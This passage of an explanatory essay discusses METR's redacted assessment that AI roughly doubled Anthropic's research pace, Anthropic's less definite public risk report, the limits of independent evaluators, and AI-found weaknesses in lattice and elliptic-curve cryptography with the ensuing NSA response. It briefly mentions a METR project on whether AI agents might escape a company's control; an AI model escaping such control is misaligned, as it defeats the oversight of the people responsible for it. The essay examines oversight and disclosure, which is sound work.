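METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
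| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't rule out a small acceleration. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because the scores for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

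Most of the METR team concluded, partly from evidence that readers can't see, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Progress may be slower on other kinds of tasks, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

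METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled and the effects of the different causes add together, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI.

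Employees' own impressions were much more dramatic. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight, but they don't necessarily contradict its estimate. Suppose AI speeds up half of a project 12 times and leaves the other half, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged (the even split is invented). The whole project then goes

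1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

times as fast.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic could redact any information in the assessment that was not already public. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Readers therefore know that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but not how thoroughly it could look for one.

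Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." It had explained its position more fully in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it might help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It would therefore give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. After the assessment came out, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

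METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasons. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Redactions had mattered less in an earlier project, which also involved Google, Meta and OpenAI and examined whether AI agents might escape a company's control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The speed of research is probably harder to discuss without revealing how a company trains its models.

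A company can also withhold evidence by never putting it in a report, which leaves nothing to redact. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left out the details.

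### The August risk report

METR also compared a public version of Anthropic's reasoning with a private one. In a risk report published on August 14, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

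METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it suggested that the company had ruled out something it privately considered plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

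| Date in 2026 | Source | Statement about the effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| July | Thomas Kwa of METR, from public data | Coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output |
| August | Anthropic, public report | Research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| August | Anthropic, private report | Just under two, but more than two is plausible |
| November 5 | METR | Progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |

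These statements don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR's November estimate compared progress with an earlier period, when researchers already had some AI help. Kwa (2026), a former member of Soares's team at MIRI, estimated the output of individual researchers. He started from Anthropic's disclosure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Other people at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Outsiders can make such estimates without secret information, but they have to guess how much the extra code is worth.

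In August Anthropic had kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, it did so with noticeably less conviction than before, and its models had reached the top of its best tests, so those tests could no longer measure further progress. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further. Cotra read the November assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

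### What an evaluator can correct

The August case shows an advantage over complete secrecy, because someone outside the company read the private version, found that the public one was misleading, and was free to say so. In May, METR (2026) had already written that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access in August, which is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize the company without being shut out.

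But METR's correction came 83 days after the August report. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made about as much progress in those 83 days as it would once have made in five and a half months. The arrangement also does little to correct METR's own mistakes. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. More readers would help most with evidence like that. A blogger corrected Herr and colleagues' estimate of how often people rediscover software flaws because their spreadsheet was public, but nobody can do the same for the redacted part of METR's assessment.

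In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), Gyges argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. The two critical reviews count against the idea that METR simply defers to Anthropic. But Gyges's point about authority still holds, because Anthropic decides whether METR comes back, which requests to grant and what METR may publish.

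Cotra (2026) raises a different difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor normally checks a company's claims against an accepted standard, but there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra argues that the field can't develop such standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Research speed has the same problem, since even the METR team did not fully agree on the estimate.

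### Three reasons to want the same facts

The redacted evidence could help a rival train better models, which also makes it worth money to Anthropic, and it could help a government decide whether to intervene. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed a particular item because it was dangerous, valuable or likely to invite regulation. Competitors could use an analysis of bottlenecks, for example, to decide where to invest, and regulators could use it to judge how soon they should be concerned.

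Anthropic also has reasons not to play down the acceleration. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to slow down and for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports his case. The company also allowed METR to publish the alarming conclusion. But Anthropic's explanation would be easier to accept if it were willing to show the evidence in confidence to officials who don't build AI.

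On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on December 4 on the grounds that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

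Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still give it to his committee confidentially, and asked for a copy by December 11. Mowshowitz had already suggested that the US Congress subpoena the company.

Byrne's argument is good, because Anthropic's stated reasons are about competitors and a committee of legislators is not one. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since each new reader adds to the risk. Even METR, which handles such secrets professionally, had two security incidents in 2026, though it says in its *Updates* that it believes no sensitive information was accessed. A technical body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, might be a safer custodian than a committee. Anthropic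 could also set a date for releasing the evidence. Details of how it trained its 2026 models will presumably be worth less to rivals once those models are out of date, which will happen sooner if progress is faster.

### What the law requires

American state laws do little to separate these motives. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers must publish safety documents but may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Because protecting a trade secret is a sufficient reason, a developer doesn't have to show that publication would be dangerous.

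The rule applies to documents that developers publish to comply with the act, not to assessments that evaluators publish voluntarily. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services private summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But these summaries can leave out the same qualifications that were missing from Anthropic's public report in August. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and lets them redact trade secrets.

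Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, and developers will not be able to refuse them, whereas METR needed an invitation from Anthropic.

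## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic had two sets of findings about encryption, both from work with its internal AI models. It showed the first set to outside cryptographers and published it two weeks later. It reported the second set to the US government, as OpenAI did with a finding of its own. By December 7, neither the companies nor the government had said which encryption was affected.

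### What encryption depends on

Public-key cryptography, which GCHQ invented and kept secret, depends on problems that are easy to set and seem very hard to solve. To break RSA, an attacker has to find the two primes that multiply to give a huge number. To break elliptic-curve encryption, the attacker has to find how many times someone added a point on the curve to itself. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but cryptographers trust them because capable people have attacked them for decades without much success. A large quantum computer could solve both. Nobody has built one, but spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later if someone does.

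To prepare for this, the US standards agency NIST adopted post-quantum standards, which use problems that should resist quantum computers too. The two that matter here are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In simplified form, the public key is a table of numbers A and a list b, where

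b = As + e (mod q).

Here s is the secret, e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Anyone could find s with ordinary algebra if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when they are present. To keep keys short, the standards use structured lattices, in which A consists of a few blocks and the first row of each block determines the rest. An attacker may be able to exploit this pattern. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses ML-KEM, usually alongside an older method.

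### The lattice results

On November 16 Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers results about lattices that an internal version of Claude had found. It also shared them with the US government before publication (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). On November 30 it released four papers, with proofs that a computer can check. Three support the security of lattice encryption. The fourth describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

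The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its verdict the same day. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel explained that the advance is asymptotic, meaning that it shows up only as the problem gets very large. For a fixed number of blocks of size n, the new attack takes roughly

n^(c log n)

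steps, where c is a constant. The cost of earlier attacks grew exponentially or nearly so. The new attack's cost grows far more slowly but starts much higher. The table illustrates this with invented constants, assuming that the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one n^(20 log₂ n).

| Block size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
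| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |

In this example, the new attack has an advantage only when the blocks have more than 4,096 rows. The real standards use blocks of 256 rows and gain security by adding more blocks, not larger ones, so their stronger versions are no closer to that threshold. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" when it has an advantage only at sizes too large to be used in practice. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest versions of either standard.

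CIRG also reported that Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and none of any kind on unstructured lattices. It expected others to improve the new attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards in use. It advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily. It also recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining methods that rely on different mathematics, and developing more alternatives. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

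Publishing these results was an easy decision. Secrecy would have prevented almost no misuse (B in the basic calculation), because nobody could carry out the attack. The value lost to secrecy (D) would have been large, because the people who might strengthen the attack or design a replacement work at universities and companies around the world, and engineers were about to build the standards into equipment that will last for decades.

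CIRG also asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. This would be very useful because if companies publish only their successful attacks, nobody else can tell whether a system survived a year of attempts or was never attacked by a model.

### Two weeks of rumor

Between November 16 and 30, enough people knew about the lattice results for word to get out, but too few to correct the false rumors that followed. People on social media claimed, wrongly, that someone had broken RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had seen a "very significant" result, but that it did not concern RSA. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase published a notice telling customers it knew of no specific, immediate threat.

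CIRG's launch made the rumors worse. On the weekend before publication, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the group's website. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the site listed the members and a "forthcoming" statement, but not the statement's subject. Weis then wrote that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant the post as an announcement or a hint. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) calls it ironic that a group formed to give calm advice had fed the speculation, because people took the coordination itself as evidence of a catastrophe.

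Knodel wishes everyone had waited for the disclosure, and thinks responsible communication sometimes means "waiting to communicate." That is good advice for people who have seen a result and might otherwise hint at it. It is harder to ask this of outsiders, who had no way to know whether the rumors were baseless. Anthropic or CIRG could instead have announced the publication date and said that the results concerned lattices and did not affect any encryption in use. An attacker would have learned almost nothing from that.

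CIRG provided limited outside review. Its members come from universities and companies in several countries and serve in a personal capacity. But Anthropic chose who saw the results early, and when the group launched, it had not explained how it would pick incidents or publish its findings. Some members specialize in lattice cryptography, so they have a stake in its reputation, much as the flu researchers who advised the US biosecurity board had a stake in publishing flu research. This matters less here because Anthropic released the papers along with the verdict, so any cryptographer can check whether the group was too lenient.

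### The weaknesses that nobody has named

Much less is known about the second set of findings, and some of it comes only from anonymous sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been talking privately with the Trump administration since the summer. The companies said their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story with two anonymous sources, adds that all three companies paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had.

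| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Private talks between the companies and the administration begin | Anonymous sources |
| October | Anthropic's cryptography research goes on hold | One anonymous source |
| November | Google's nearly stops | Anonymous sources |
| December 2 | The NSA urges a faster move to post-quantum encryption; three government bodies say there is no immediate, widespread threat | Official statements |
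| December 3 | NIST says it will bring forward the retirement of older encryption | Official statement |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they separately found weaknesses | Company statement |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering rules for such research | Anonymous sources |

The NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. It told the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The agency wrote that the discoveries, along with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" (text reproduced in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). On the same day, in a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office, it said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

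Both descriptions can be accurate. An attack may be too expensive now but affordable in a few years, and an agency that has to protect secrets for decades needs to act early. But few readers would have worked this out, and investors acted on the warnings before doing so. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Within hours of the NSA's warning, someone moved 50 bitcoins out of each of four wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year, although nobody can be sure why. By Saturday a US official was telling Caputo and colleagues that "people don't need to hoard food."

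The secrecy also led people to confuse the two sets of findings. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the NSA's warning with Anthropic's lattice papers. If that had been right, the NSA would have been hurrying people toward the standards that had the problem. Matishak and Martin noticed that the NSA's guidance left those standards unchanged and that the agency had mentioned several companies, which suggested that the warning was about something else. Anthropic and OpenAI settled the question three days later by stating that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. In the meantime, a cautious engineer who had read about weak lattices might have put off the move to quantum-resistant encryption, the opposite of what the NSA wanted.

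### Guessing from the guidance

The NSA could not give useful advice without revealing something about the problem. It told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used by websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies. It suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap.

Filippo Valsorda worked only from public clues, as Georgy Flerov had in 1942. He compared the methods that the NSA had flagged with those it tolerated, and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and a larger curve might be acceptable for a while. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat until somebody built a quantum computer that could run it.

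*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) gathers several other clues. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him the elliptic curve P-256 was broken, though he cautioned that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from most people. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

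None of these guesses had been confirmed by December 7. The pattern that Valsorda noticed also has an innocent explanation, which is that the NSA had not approved any of the flagged methods for national security systems. If he is right about P-256, that would not revive the old suspicion that the NSA had planted a backdoor in it. The companies say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so even an honestly chosen curve could have one.

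### What operators can do without the details

Outsiders still lack official answers to at least six questions:

- which encryption methods are affected
- how much cheaper the weaknesses make an attack
- how the models found them
- exactly when each company made its discovery
- whether the two companies found the same weakness
- whether the NSA already knew about it.

People who run computer systems can start work without any of these answers. The NSA advised them to list every public-key method they use, modernize the systems that issue digital certificates, move their web services to the current version of the protocol that secures connections, and decide what to do with equipment that nobody can update. NIST and others recommend crypto agility, which NIST defines as the capabilities needed to replace cryptographic algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. Richard Horne, who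 heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggested asking cloud providers about their plans. He wanted organizations with sensitive data to speed up, but advised a measured approach for most users.

The missing details matter more for deciding what to replace first and how fast. Suppose an organization has 600 systems that use 256-bit elliptic curves and 400 that use RSA, and can replace 500 in the first year (these numbers are invented). If only the curves are weak, the organization can fix 500 vulnerable systems that year if it knows this, but only about 300 if it doesn't and replaces systems in random order. One harm of secrecy is that the other 200 stay exposed for longer.

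Soghoian expects a rushed replacement to cost much more than a planned one and to knock some important systems offline. He also criticizes NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, for a brief statement that named no methods and did not seem to address the secret findings. He would like the government to speak through NIST rather than the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

The companies' actions are probably a better guide to the danger than their statements. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption. They are now doing it by the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. The companies know the details and are accepting a large expense, which suggests that they take the problem seriously. The schedule also suggests that they think they have months rather than days.

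### Was it right to keep them secret?

The case for withholding the methods is strong. A software maker can usually fix a flaw in a few months, but replacing the world's encryption takes years. A 90-day deadline like Project Zero's would therefore leave most users exposed to attackers who could use the methods to read messages or forge signatures. Publishing the lattice papers carried no such risk, so it was reasonable to treat the two sets of findings differently.

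The government and the companies also kept the affected methods secret, and their reason for this is less clear. Naming the methods might show attackers where to look, but the guidance had already led people to suspect 256-bit curves. If that suspicion is right, attackers already have the clue, while many operators are still waiting for confirmation. If it is wrong, people are replacing the wrong systems first. Officials may have a good reason that they can't disclose. For example, some of the weaknesses may be easier to rediscover than others.

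The decision also lacks two safeguards. The companies gave no date or condition for publishing their methods, though they could have promised to publish once a given share of important systems had moved. No independent group has published an assessment of how serious the weaknesses are. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and posed no immediate threat, which is more than the public had for the supposed type H toxin in 2013. But the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which works closely with the NSA.

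Academic cryptographers would be more independent, and some apparently know the details. As Soghoian understands it, they have sworn to keep them secret and, if they spoke out, could lose access to information about the biggest event of their careers. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and then let them talk. A panel like CIRG could publish a rough estimate of what an attack would cost without describing the method, as CIRG did for the lattice results. This would help a hospital judge whether it has six months or five years to prepare.

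### The NSA's proposals

According to the Reuters story, the NSA is considering going well beyond the existing pauses and has shared three proposals with AI companies. The first would require security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work. The second would require companies to limit how far their customers can use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. The third would give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

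Reuters could not find out whether the proposals would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions. OpenAI pointed to its joint statement with Anthropic, which confirms only something close to the second proposal. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The statement does not mention a pause, and the companies defended testing their models' code-breaking abilities as a way to give defenders time to act.

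Giving the NSA a first look would create a conflict of interest, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting American systems. It might prefer to use a new weakness for a few years before letting anyone fix it, as it did with EternalBlue. The proposal would be less worrying if the agency had to take each finding to the board that reviews secret software flaws, where other departments have a vote. Soghoian thinks even this process favors secrecy.

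Security clearances would shrink the group of people who can spot a mistake. They are generally available only to US citizens, and AI companies employ many researchers who aren't citizens. People with clearances can also face prosecution for revealing secrets, so a researcher who thought the government was hiding too much would have few safe ways to object.

Around 1980 the United States tried a milder approach, voluntary review. The NSA was worried about academic papers on cryptography, and the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes or for a paper to be withheld, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements, but researchers could still publish.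 One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented.

That scheme applied to finished papers, while the reported proposals would determine who may do the research. The study group also published its recommendations, whereas the public knows about the 2026 proposals only through leaks. One weakness of the old scheme was that any academic could ignore it. In 2026 the NSA needed the cooperation of only a few companies, which is easier to get. But those companies may find it hard to refuse, since they have much more to lose than a tenured professor did. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

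### Should the research stop?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government was right to take charge. On a December 6 podcast, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government should decide "who sees what when." He has a point, because the NSA knows far more than an AI company about who might use a weakness. VandeHei, who criticizes the secrecy in places, also thinks the government's approach looks like "smart, proactive thinking."

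Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, accepts caution about disclosure but not about research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that encryption earns trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Soghoian likewise thinks telling AI companies to stop is unwise and won't work. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the same objection, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

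*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro 2026) cites the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government hold the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. The case shows an outsider correcting a government's mistake, but it is weaker evidence about the NSA's current proposals because Blaze's finding did not endanger encryption that people already relied on. By December 7, large technology companies and independent experts were also arguing that research controls would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller 2026).

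A small calculation helps separate the arguments. Suppose a hostile laboratory has a yearly rate of 0.25 for finding a certain weakness by itself (an invented figure). Its chance of finding the weakness within three years is

1 − e^(−0.75) ≈ 53%.

A pause in American research does not lower this number. It removes the additional risk that the hostile laboratory steals the finding from an American company, which intelligence officials reportedly fear China might do. But it also means losing the chance that an American company finds the weakness first and warns people.

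The value of that warning depends on which encryption the research is about. For RSA and elliptic curves, another discovery would add fairly little, because the government has already told everyone to replace them. A temporary pause on that research might be justified if theft is a serious risk. A warning about the post-quantum standards would be far more valuable, since the world is about to rely on them for decades and a standard is much easier to change before everyone has adopted it. Anthropic's lattice papers are this second kind of research. The company published them in November even though its cryptography work had reportedly been on hold since October, so either it had finished them earlier or the pause did not cover them. A broader rule might block papers like these.

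### How soon will someone else find them?

The two separate discoveries suggest a rediscovery rate much higher than the 6% to 22% a year that researchers measured for ordinary software flaws, but a single coincidence is poor evidence for any particular number. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic made the same discovery three months apart (an invented interval, since they are withholding the dates). The simplest estimate of the rediscovery rate r is then 1/0.25, or 4 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 15.

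The difference is large in practice. Under an executive order from June, US agencies have until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange. The table shows the chance that no third party finds the weakness in the next four years.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Chance that nobody else finds it in four years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 4 | About one in nine million |

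The estimate of 4 may be too high because the public is more likely to hear about a weakness that more than one company has found, and might never hear about one that only a single company has found. The two companies also build similar models and probably test them in similar ways, so each is more likely to find what the other finds than a laboratory with weaker models would be.

Other considerations suggest that r will rise. Laboratories elsewhere are catching up, and they now know that AI can find such weaknesses, which was only a rumor before December. Valsorda's analysis also gives them a plausible place to start. The announcement was necessary to get people to replace their encryption, but it probably shortened the time the secret will last.

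It also matters whether the companies found the same weakness. If there were N weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and each company found one at random, they would find the same one with probability 1/N. A match would therefore suggest that there are few to find, and that a third laboratory with similar models will probably find the same one. If the weaknesses are different, each may stay secret for longer, but there are probably more that nobody has found yet. In that case, keeping these two secret would protect the older encryption less than it seems to, and the case for replacing it quickly would be stronger. The companies and the NSA presumably know whether the weaknesses are the same, and they could make that public without describing either one.
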